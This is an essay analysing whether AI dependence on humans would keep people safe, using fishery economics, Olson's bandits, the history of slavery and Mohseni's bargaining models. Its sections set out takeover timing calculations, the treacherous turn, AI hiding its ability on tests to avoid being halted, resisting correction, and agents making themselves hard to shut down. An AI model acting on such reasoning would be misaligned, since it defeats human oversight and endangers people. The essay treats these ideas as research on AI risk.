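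The condition on costs can save even a species that breeds very slowly. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if fish are scattered across the ocean, the catch per fisherman falls towards zero as the fish disappear, so a profit-seeking owner leaves some of them alone for ever. Fish that swim in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch to the end. Sinn added that some species cannot recover once their numbers fall below a minimum. If fishing is still profitable at that minimum, such a species can die out even though catching the last fish would be unprofitable.

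Economists still disagree about how often this would happen in practice. In 2007 Quentin Grafton and colleagues reported that owners of real fisheries would maximise profit by keeping more fish than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) contrasted this result with Clark's. In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "regrettably, not baseless". Grafton's team answered in a comment with the same title that nobody could presume extinction, even for a slow-growing stock and a much higher discount rate.

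Much of the dispute was about how the catch responds to fishing effort and to the size of the stock. In Grafton's model, the catch is proportional to effort raised to a power α, times the stock raised to a power β. Clark showed that extinction can be optimal in this model if α + β is 1 or less, but never if it is more than 1. According to Munro and Sumaila, who took Clark's side, the Grafton team's estimate of this sum for one fishery was exactly 1.

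### From fish to people

The comparison of growth rates is the part of Clark's result that applies most directly to an AI. For an AI, d would depend on the best alternative use of its resources. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by the volunteer-supported site AISafety.info, describes a scenario in which a superintelligence has uncontested control of the world and its industry doubles much faster than any economy has so far. An industry that doubled every two years would return about 41 per cent a year. World population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year, so an AI that could use the same land and power for its own factories would have little reason to wait for human society to grow.

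Very long-term goals would not be enough to make an AI treat society gently. A patient investor still moves money out of slow-growing assets and into fast-growing ones. Similarly, the more an AI cares about the distant future, the more it gains from whatever grows fastest now.

The comparison fails because a dead fish can be sold, while an employer who kills an engineer gains nothing and loses the engineer's work. In this respect people are more like dairy cows than fish. An AI that got rid of people would still gain the land, electricity and materials they use, and they could no longer switch it off. It would weigh those gains against the value of their continued work.

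Clark's fishery model leaves out this kind of displacement because people seldom want a patch of sea for anything else. Land animals face it more often. The number of African elephants fell by about half during the 1980s. Ivory hunters killed many of them, but elephants also need a lot of land, and where crops earn more than elephants do, farmers have a reason to take that land even if ivory is worthless. Humans would be in a similar position if an AI had a more valuable use for the places where they live.

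People can also fight back. This makes them hard to harm at first, but it gets easier as their numbers and organisation shrink, unlike fish, which become harder to catch as they grow scarcer. Survivors in remote places might be hard to find, but the AISafety.info article points out that an AI would not have to look for them, since the waste heat from its industry could kill them. This assumes that the AI has already taken control and cares nothing for people. The article allows that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly.

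### Several AIs and one society

An AI that would preserve society if it were the only AI might still help ruin it if there were others. Suppose an AI can overload the power grid to do extra computing. It gains 10 units of whatever it values, but future users of the grid lose 30 units in total because of the damage. If several identical AIs use the grid, they share that loss equally.

| Number of AIs | Cost to the AI that overloads the grid | Does it gain by doing so? | Result for each AI if all do it |
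|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | no | −20 |
| 2 | 15 | no | −20 |
| 4 | 7.5 | yes | −20 |

With four AIs, each gains 2.5 units by overloading the grid, whatever the others do. So all four overload it, and each ends up 20 units worse off than if none had. They have the same goals and foresight as the single AI that left the grid alone. In general, an AI in this position holds back only if the total damage it would cause, divided by the number of AIs, is more than its own gain.

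Users of a shared resource who meet repeatedly can do better by punishing anyone who takes too much. According to Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, this is least likely to work in countries with many short-lived users, a resource that grows slowly and a government with little power to punish. AI systems could easily fit that description. Companies often replace a model within a year or two, millions of copies can run at once, and a wrecked chip factory takes years to rebuild. But many copies of one model might behave like a single owner if they all pursued the same goal, because each would then count damage to the others as its own loss.

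Mistakes can have the same effect as competition. Suppose that society collapses if an AI takes more than some threshold, and the AI knows only that the threshold is between 20 and 100 units, with every value equally likely. It keeps what it takes if society survives and gets nothing otherwise. Taking 20 is safe. Taking 50 brings a 37.5 per cent chance of collapse but gives the highest average gain, 50 × 0.625, or about 31, so an AI that maximises its expected gain takes 50. If it had known that the threshold was at least 60, it would have taken 60 and run no risk. Whether uncertainty makes an AI cautious depends on how much worse collapse is for it than a small gain, and this AI loses only what it would have taken.

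The danger grows when many systems each make their own estimate, because they all lose power if even one badly overestimates what the grid can withstand. If each of five AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

### When to stop waiting

So far, the AI has needed society throughout the period the calculation covers. But an AI that plans ahead might expect to stop needing society at some point, and behave well only until then. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, and nobody has measured their real equivalents.

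Suppose that an AI wants to remove human control permanently. If it acts now, it has a probability q of surviving without people. If it waits T years, it will be able to survive for certain, but each year there is a hazard h that people will shut it down first. Its chance of lasting T years is exp(−hT), so it waits if

exp(−hT) > q

If q is 0.3 and T is 10 years, an AI facing a hazard h of 5 per cent a year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting the ten years, so it waits. At 20 per cent a year the chance is under 14 per cent, so it acts now. Waiting and acting now are equally good at a hazard of about 12 per cent. If the AI also discounts the future, its discount rate adds to h and makes it act sooner.

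An AI that is waiting to strike looks exactly like one that intends no harm. It may run the power grid well for ten years, but that record would be evidence only that it still needed people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed. The AI hides its plan because people who discovered it would shut the AI down.

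A real AI could strike now, wait until it was certain to survive, or act at any time in between. Suppose its chance of surviving alone rises steadily from 30 per cent now to 100 per cent in ten years. The best time to strike depends on the hazard it faces while waiting.

| Yearly shutdown hazard | Best time to act | Chance of surviving alone at that time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
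| 5% | after 10 years | 100% | 61% |
| 10% | after 5.7 years | 70% | 40% |
| 20% | after 0.7 years | 35% | 30% |

In the middle row, the AI acts while there is still a 30 per cent chance that it cannot survive without people, because waiting longer would be riskier. This conflicts with the virus-and-host argument, which tends to assume that people are safe until an AI has replaced everything they supply. A reliable date for that replacement would give only the latest time at which such an AI would strike.

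This does not mean that people should avoid threatening AI systems with shutdown, because the same oversight that raises h can also lower q. People who watch an AI closely are better placed to stop an attempted takeover. If oversight cut q from 0.3 to 0.1, the AI in the simpler version would wait even at a hazard of 20 per cent. A threat is most dangerous when it makes an AI expect to be shut down later without making a takeover harder now.

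### The bandit who settles down

Human rulers have faced similar choices about how hard to exploit people they need. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asked why anyone would prefer a warlord who robs them every year to bandits who rob them once and leave. In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed heavily but fought off roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently much preferred this arrangement.

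Olson explained it by the bandits' incentives. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. His victims then have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and keeps rivals out, collects more in the long run by taking only a share. His subjects keep the rest, so they go on working. He also has a reason to prevent murder and pay for some public goods, because living, productive subjects pay more tax. Olson thought him more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle than a wolf that hunts elk.

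The stationary bandit still takes as much as he can, raising taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. If this happens at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars of income. He also spends too little on public goods. At that rate, he would refuse a project that costs him one dollar and raises national income by two, because he would get back only 67 cents in tax. His demand for revenue has no natural limit, because rulers can always spend more on armies, prestige and conquest.

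The arithmetic of the four AIs also applies to politics. Olson reckoned that a lobby representing 1 per cent of a country's income has a reason to stop seeking favours only when they cost the country a hundred times what the lobby gains.

Olson's theory also explains when a settled ruler goes back to plunder. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 30 years gains more by taxing it, while one who expects to fall within five years gains more by seizing it. Olson wrote that a dictator who cares only about the coming year has the incentives of a roving bandit. He may promise to respect property, but no court is strong enough to hold him to it. The risk of being overthrown therefore affects a dictator much as the risk of shutdown affects the AI in the timing example.

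In a 2006 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao were not profit-maximisers. The famines under both men support his objection. At least five million people died in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s, while the government kept exporting grain. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed many more. Both governments depended on peasants for food, but they could lose millions of them and still have a peasantry, and both leaders stayed in power until they died.

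Olson also chose examples from states that lasted. A ruler who wrecked his own territory would probably have lost it to a neighbour and left fewer monuments and records, so the rulers historians know best may be more restrained than average. Olson claims only that settled rule is better than anarchy, which is a low standard.

### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

If the need for taxes restrains rulers, those who live on oil money should treat their citizens worse. They need foreign companies and a few thousand skilled workers, and could ignore nearly everyone else. An AI that ran mostly on automated industry would have a similar source of income.

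Political scientists have tested part of this prediction, with conflicting results. In 2001 Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons don't separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries. When they followed individual countries over much longer periods, they found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the oil money.

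Selection is a serious problem here, because a country can look dependent on oil when bad government has already ruined its other industries. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Elections are also a poor measure of how well people live. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs but little say over who rules them, while in Equatorial Guinea much of the population stayed poor as the ruling family grew rich.

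The Gulf states also provide evidence against the virus-and-host argument. They rely on migrant workers for nearly all of their manual labour, yet treat them much worse than citizens, whose labour they need far less. Rulers can easily replace any particular migrant, whereas citizens have relatives in the government and could cause serious trouble at home. Being needed as a group does little to protect people who are individually easy to replace and have no power to make demands.

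### Horses, livestock and forced labour

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. No one planned the decline, but as tractors and trucks took over, farmers bred fewer foals and sold older animals for slaughter. Feeding the animals had taken roughly a quarter of American cropland, which farmers could now use for something they could sell.

The decline took decades, and horses remained useful on some farms long after the first tractors appeared. An observer in 1920 could have pointed to the millions of horses still at work as proof that farms needed them. The number of American horses later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding them. This reason for keeping horses is closer to alignment than to dependence. Unlike horses, people can also protect themselves by owning property, voting and organising against whoever wants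 to replace them.

Livestock show what can happen when the need lasts. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there would be if people did not eat them. Most chickens raised for meat live about six weeks. Each year, hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds within a day or so of hatching, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Farmers depend on chickens as a species, and on hens in particular, but this does not protect the male chicks.

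Even the survival of livestock is weak evidence that exploiters preserve what they exploit, because livestock are by definition the animals that people chose to keep. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, but the last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627. Humans preserved a version they had bred to be smaller and easier to manage. An AI that kept people because they were useful might change them in similar ways.

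Slavery is a closer comparison, because the enslavers could foresee the consequences of their actions and the people they enslaved could resist. Ships brought roughly a million enslaved Africans to Jamaica, though traders sold some of them on to other places. When slavery ended there in 1834, only about 310,000 enslaved people remained. Sugar planters depended completely on their labour, but while the slave trade lasted, many planters found it cheaper to buy new captives than to keep people healthy enough to raise children. By contrast, about 400,000 captives arrived in what became the United States, where the enslaved population had grown to nearly 4 million by 1860.

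Differences in disease and crops account for some of that gap, so it doesn't show exactly how much replacement mattered. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, Jamaican planters had a much stronger reason to keep enslaved people alive, but the enslaved population continued to shrink. In the United States, where it grew, enslaved people were very valuable to their owners but still lived under violence and could be sold away from their families.

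A captor can also realize too late that he needs his captives. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, when its leaders expected to win quickly. By February 1942, about two million of the prisoners had died of hunger, cold, disease and shootings. When the war dragged on and German industry ran short of workers, the government began sending survivors to mines and factories.

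Records of forced labour omit most of the people whom captors decided not to keep. Olson suggests that hunting and gathering bands had little or no reason to hold slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. The same reasoning would apply to an AI's human workers if machines made their work worth less than the cost of feeding and supervising them. A captor with no use for prisoners can release them or kill them, so this reasoning does not show what the AI would do.

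### Institutions that need people

People could stop being needed even without an AI that has goals of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even gradual progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, as people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile system.

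Part of the reason, in their account, is that institutions serve people because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Citizens can therefore put pressure on both even where the law gives them no explicit power. A government that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI systems could do the work, provide tax revenue and staff the army, that pressure would weaken, and people would have to rely more on elections and laws to keep institutions serving them. Companies that no longer needed workers could also use their profits to lobby against those laws, so people's loss of economic influence could reduce their political influence too.

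Defenders of the virus-and-host argument are reassured that AI needs people, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens as everyone else needs people less. AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a ruler with an obedient machine army would not need anyone's consent.

History gives this argument some support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on them as soldiers and munitions workers in the First World War. But campaigners had demanded the vote for decades, and other countries extended it in peacetime, so it is hard to say how much the government's need for people contributed.

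Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Rich countries spend a large share of their budgets on people who have stopped working, and few have tried to abandon the old. Pensioners vote in large numbers and have children who care about them, and most voters expect to grow old. This suggests that people can remain secure after their labour loses its value, provided they keep political power or the affection of those who have it.

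Whether people would keep such power depends partly on how they respond as they begin to lose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people are disempowered. Workers who could see their bargaining power disappearing might strike or vote for limits on automation, which the horses of 1915 could not do. They would have to act while employers and governments still needed them, before their labour became easy to replace.

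## Bargaining models of humans and a more capable AI

A strike works because the employer loses something when the workers walk out. If an AI needs people, they could bargain with it in much the same way. Some economists and legal scholars think this would let people live well even if the AI cared nothing for them. How well they lived would depend on what each side would have left if they failed to agree.

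### A fair bargain can leave someone worse off

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will share the gains from an agreement. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails, and neither will accept less. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. When the parties care only about money and bargain equally well, they split the gains equally.

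Suppose a farmer earns $30,000 a year until a bottling company drills a well next door. If they can't agree on how to share the groundwater, the company will pump so much that the farmer earns $10,000 and the company $60,000. If they cooperate, they could earn $100,000 together, which is $30,000 more than without a deal. If they split that gain equally, the farmer gets $25,000 and the company $75,000. The farmer signs because $25,000 is more than $10,000, though it is less than the $30,000 he earned before the company arrived.

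Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that people could end up in the farmer's position. In his model, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares enough about them or they have enough leverage over it. Leverage is the power to harm the other party or withhold something it needs.

### How independent an AI can be before exchange fails

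In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the share of resources that humans get |
| x̄ | the share that keeps humans productive enough to support the AI |
| x_h | the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI |
| s | human productivity with AI (1 before AI) |
| κ | the AI's capability, or how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
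| θ | the AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help |
| α | the AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | the fraction of their former welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| p | the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

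For his calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare to 1 − e^(−sx), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They return to that level when sx = 1, so x_h is 1/s.

Now take an AI with no care for humans (α = 0). If it keeps everything, it produces θκ. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep them productive, it produces κ(1 − x). Sharing is better for the AI only if 1 − x is more than θ, so it will never give up more than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if they get more than x_h. A deal that improves on both sides' position without each other therefore exists only if

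θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The table shows this limit when it takes a fifth of all resources to keep humans productive.

| Human productivity s | Share that restores former welfare | Share that keeps humans productive | θ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

AI can help here by making people more productive, so they need fewer resources to live as well as before. Beyond s = 5 this doesn't change the limit, because the AI has to give people a fifth of the resources anyway to get any work from them.

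The AI's capability, κ, does not appear in the condition because a larger κ raises what the AI can produce alone and with people by the same proportion. A vastly more capable AI would face the same limit if it still needed people to the same degree.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. The most it would give up to avoid a breakdown then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ, which is just γ for a fully independent AI. Suppose s is 10, so people need a tenth of the resources to keep their former welfare, and they could destroy 50 units of the AI's output. If the AI could produce 100 units, γ is 0.5 and the threat is big enough to protect that welfare. If it could produce 1,000, γ is 0.05 and the threat is too small. Even a successful threat would not make the relationship a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

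### Being needed and still getting only upkeep

Even when one possible deal would benefit both sides, they may agree on a different one. Suppose an AI can do nothing without people (θ = 0), s is 2, x̄ is 0.2, and people would lose half their former welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution gives people a welfare of about 0.65, slightly more than the 0.63 they had before. But as the AI's bargaining power p approaches 1, the solution gives people only enough to keep them productive, or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Here that is a welfare of 0.33, about half of what they had before, which they accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32.

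Upkeep would not necessarily leave people miserable. If s were 10, the same fifth of resources would give them a welfare of 0.86, well above their starting point. The outcome also depends on what lets the AI bargain so well when it has everything to lose. Mohseni uses p for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position, and assumes they grow with capability.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62 per cent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off even without any alignment. Bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent of all combinations, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

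People can also lose their leverage by competing with one another. Suppose two towns can each make a chip that an AI cannot do without. Each town was worth 60 before AI and would be left with 30 if it lost the contract. If one town asks for 50, the other can ask for 49, and so on until both ask for 30, half of what each was worth before AI. Mohseni proves that identical suppliers in this position get only their disagreement payoff (here, 30), however badly the AI needs the chip. The result requires that each town be able to supply everything the AI wants. If the AI needed both factories at full capacity, or if the towns negotiated together, neither could take the other's business.

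AI systems might also compete for human workers, which would raise the human share. Mohseni shows that it would rise no further than 1 − θ, because an AI that doesn't care about people at all wouldn't give them more than their help is worth. That limit falls to zero as the AI systems become independent of people.

Averages can hide large differences among people. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the input that the AI depends on. Without any alignment, this group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to have an α of 0.81 to stay better off when θ is only 0.5. However, Mohseni gave the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the small group's values for both, the majority would also need no alignment at a θ of 0.5.

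### How much the AI would have to care

An AI that does not depend on people and faces no threat from them loses some output on every unit of resources it leaves them. It will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Without leverage, people must rely entirely on alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals include what is good for humans.

Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h units of output. It gives people a welfare b, which is about 0.63. For the AI to prefer this to keeping everything, αb has to outweigh (1 − α)κx_h. Rearranging gives the lower bound on alignment:

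α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b)

If s is 10, the bound is 0.61 for an AI with a capability of 10 and 0.994 for one with a capability of 1,000. The less capable AI must value a unit of human welfare at 1.6 times a unit of its own output, and the more capable AI must value it at 158 times. These exact numbers depend on the units for welfare and output, so the more important result is that the bound approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows. The bound holds for any way of splitting the gains, because Mohseni derives it only from the requirement that both sides be better off.

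This rise towards 1 depends on the AI having insatiable goals. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit compared with what people would get from that unit. With insatiable goals, about 42 per cent of his 16,384 calculations required an α of 0.9 or more, but none did when he repeated them with a goal whose value did not grow with capability.

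Developers could also make an AI care about the wrong thing by training it on an imperfect measure of welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If half of the measure's weight follows people's real welfare and the other half never changes, an α of 0.9 has the same effect as an α of 0.82. When several AI systems care about people to different degrees, the less caring ones can leave the giving to the others. Mohseni also finds that misaligned variants spread unless they expect to lose at least as much to sanctions as aligned variants give to people.

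### Promises that a stronger party can break

People might try to settle terms with the AI while it still needs them, but they would face what political scientists call a commitment problem. In a 1995 study of the causes of war, James Fearon described how a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so its declining rival may prefer to act early.

Suppose people now get 60 units of wealth and the AI 40, and people can still halt the development of a more independent AI. If they let it continue, total wealth will rise to 200, but the AI will then be strong enough to limit them to 30. People will therefore halt development, even though a split of 80 and 120 would be better for both. The AI would promise them 80 today, but nobody could later make it pay more than 30.

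People may still wastefully halt the transition even if the AI cares moderately about them. In Mohseni's worked example, they do so in 65 per cent of the later conditions he tried if the AI does not care about them at all, and in 86 per cent if α, its degree of care, is 0.8. The more caring AI already gives people such a good deal that they have more to lose from change. The halts disappear once α reaches 0.998. Mohseni instead suggests building a device, while people can still halt the AI, that binds it to future terms. The device would have to keep working even if the AI became cleverer than whoever enforces those terms.

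Halting in time also requires people to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell which ones are aligned. A highly capable AI values continued operation at 10 units and has a 40 per cent chance of being detected if it hides its ability. It expects to gain 6 units by hiding, so it will underperform on tests if it loses less than 6 units by doing so.

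Mohseni proves that under these conditions an aligned AI will hide its ability, just as a misaligned one will. It expects to do good if people let it continue, so it has at least as much reason as a misaligned AI to avoid being stopped. People can then learn little about an AI's ability from a low test score, and they learn nothing about its goals if they catch it hiding that ability. The proof requires highly capable systems to be fairly rare, since people would otherwise stop trusting low scores. If a weak AI benefits people by 1 unit and a highly capable one harms them by 3 on average, the proof holds only while fewer than 36 per cent of AI systems are highly capable.

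Mohseni's aligned AI would rather deceive people than let them stop it. Many people would not call such an AI aligned. An AI that cared about honesty, or wanted people to decide for themselves whether to halt it, could reveal its ability and accept the halt. But a rule that halts every capable AI gives other AIs a reason to hide their ability, and Mohseni recommends against basing the decision on capability alone.

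### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues that people might keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other work.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. So although the AI is better at both tasks, it gains by trading fewer than five reports for each meal a person cooks. This gain exists as long as computing is scarce enough that cooking would take the AI away from more valuable work.

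The principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If they add 5 per cent to an AI's output but need 10 per cent of all resources to live as they did before, the AI has no selfish reason to pay them enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no law of economics ensures a job for everyone who wants one. According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, the principle is consistent with wages collapsing while owners of capital take most of the gains.

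Supporting a person can also use energy that could run the AI. In the example, someone who cooks for ten hours makes 20 meals, which are worth at most 100 reports to the AI. If the energy that supports that person for a day could run the AI for two more hours, the AI could write 200 reports. Mohseni notes that Smith allows for this exception: if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI might be worthwhile. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects more broadly that Smith's argument relies on simplifying assumptions that fail for strong AI.

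When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible, not certain. On that reading, he and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to. Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but whether they earn enough to cover their needs depends on how scarce computing power is and what else the AI could do with the resources people use.

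### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make peaceful trade more attractive than conflict. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If the AI has the wrong goals, the owner has strong reasons to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has strong reasons to prevent that. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Their illustrative payoffs are:

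| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because an attack might leave no courts to enforce it. Threats of punishment would not work either, since the AI already expects its owner to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for some computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades would bring each side 5,001 units, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, which would end trade for good.

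This makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 50,000, just over 2 per cent is enough. Legal rights would therefore work best where the gains from trade are large.

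The value of future trade also depends on how much each side discounts the future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and write that it would generally just mean more trades are needed before peace is the better choice. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and an attack is worth more. Discounting might not matter to parties that make thousands of trades a day, since they would barely discount from one trade to the next, but it would matter to an AI that expected its owner to replace it soon.

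Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, both sides still had something to offer each other. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, and accept that far stronger ones "may simply not need anything from humans". They think comparative advantage could delay that point for a long time. Mohseni replies that as the AI stops depending on humans, the gains from trade vanish, and so does its reason to respect the contracts.

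### An AI that can afford to leave people alone

An AI that does not need people may have little reason to harm them. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people lose influence, AIs could eliminate them more easily but would have less reason to. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's goals. But if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

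This is a good argument against an AI killing people in self-defence, but the AI might still displace them to take their land, as farmers displace elephants. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals and gives three reasons to expect better treatment for people. People can negotiate and make agreements, they might enhance their own abilities, and AI systems might protect weaker agents because they expect to be the weaker ones one day.

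A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that negotiation could turn into extortion. An AI might demand payment for not causing a disaster, then demand more as people had less to offer and became less dangerous to fight. Eventually it might offer them only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this claim. The example of the farmer and the bottling company shows how Barnett's argument could fail, since the farmer ends up poorer even though the two together earn more than he did alone.

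In Mohseni's model, the dispute is over the size of δ, the fraction of their former welfare that people lose if bargaining fails. If the AI wants nothing that people have, δ is zero. If it outbids them for land and energy, δ is positive even without violence. The model takes δ as given, so it does not predict extinction. Its test is whether people live as well as they did before AI, and they could live much worse than that and still survive.

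A rich economy would make it easier for people to pass. If s rises as fast as κ, people need a smaller and smaller share of resources, and the lower bound on alignment stops rising. It is 0.61 whether both are 10 or both are 1,000. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that the share can keep shrinking, since people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would not give up even a very small share of resources for it.

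Satiable goals would help more. An AI that wanted only enough computing power to finish one calculation might have no use for most of the world's resources. The degree of alignment required would then stay bounded however capable the AI became. But such an AI might still want extra resources in case something went wrong, or might resist anyone who tried to change its goal.

People who want to be able to correct such an AI would still need it to care about them. Suppose they put a weight c on control and, if they had full control, would correct the AI with probability ρ. Mohseni shows that an AI with all the bargaining power and a fully achieved goal worth 1 accepts their control only if α, how much it cares about them, is at least ρ/(ρ + c). With c = 0.3, the minimum α rises from 0.5 to 0.75 as the chance of correction rises from 30 to 90 per cent, so better oversight requires a more caring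 AI. The result assumes that no amount of wealth could make up for losing all control, which is a judgement about what people value.

### Does independence grow with capability?

Given his definitions, Mohseni proves that exchange fails once θ passes the limit, and that any rise in θ, δ or p leaves the human share the same or smaller. He assumes, but does not prove, that as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining power increase, people have more to lose from a breakdown, and the AI has proportionally less to lose. Without the assumption about independence, the main conclusion does not follow. If its θ stayed at 0.3, an AI could become a thousand times more capable and still find it worthwhile to pay people well.

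The assumption is plausible, because a more capable AI would be better at designing machines to replace human workers. AI that could do all human work, together with robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing, would bring θ to 1. But a more capable AI could still depend on people. A system could surpass every mathematician and still need an electrician to replace a failed transformer. People might also keep finding new tasks that only they can do, or refuse to automate the jobs that give them leverage.

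The assumption that threats become weaker is also open to question. A bomb that destroys one data centre matters less to an AI that has a thousand, but the AI would lose more from a switch that cuts the power to all of them as its output grows. γ would therefore not shrink while people controlled the switch. The switch would stop working once the AI had its own power supply.

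## Population models in which AI systems compete and depend on humans

Most of Mohseni's results treat all AI systems as one bargainer that weighs its options. In practice, companies run many different systems, make more copies of those that do well and retire the rest. Helpful or harmful behaviour could therefore spread without any AI planning it. All these systems need people, but that shared need alone does not give systems that treat people well an advantage over the others.

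### Selection without foresight

Natural selection acts wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many copies they leave. AI systems meet all three conditions. Training produces models that behave differently. Copies of a model share its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones, so behaviour passes from one model to the next. Models compete for computing power, money and users. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share weights or a training recipe. It spreads if people or machines keep devoting more computing power to it.

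Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expected competition among companies and armies to weaken safety measures, and selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread with little regard for humans. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it will usually earn more, and other firms will copy it. Careful developers could not prevent this by building unselfish agents, because selfish ones would outcompete them. Hendrycks also expected the shrewdest agents to make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems. Society's dependence on these agents would then protect them, because people would hesitate to switch them off.

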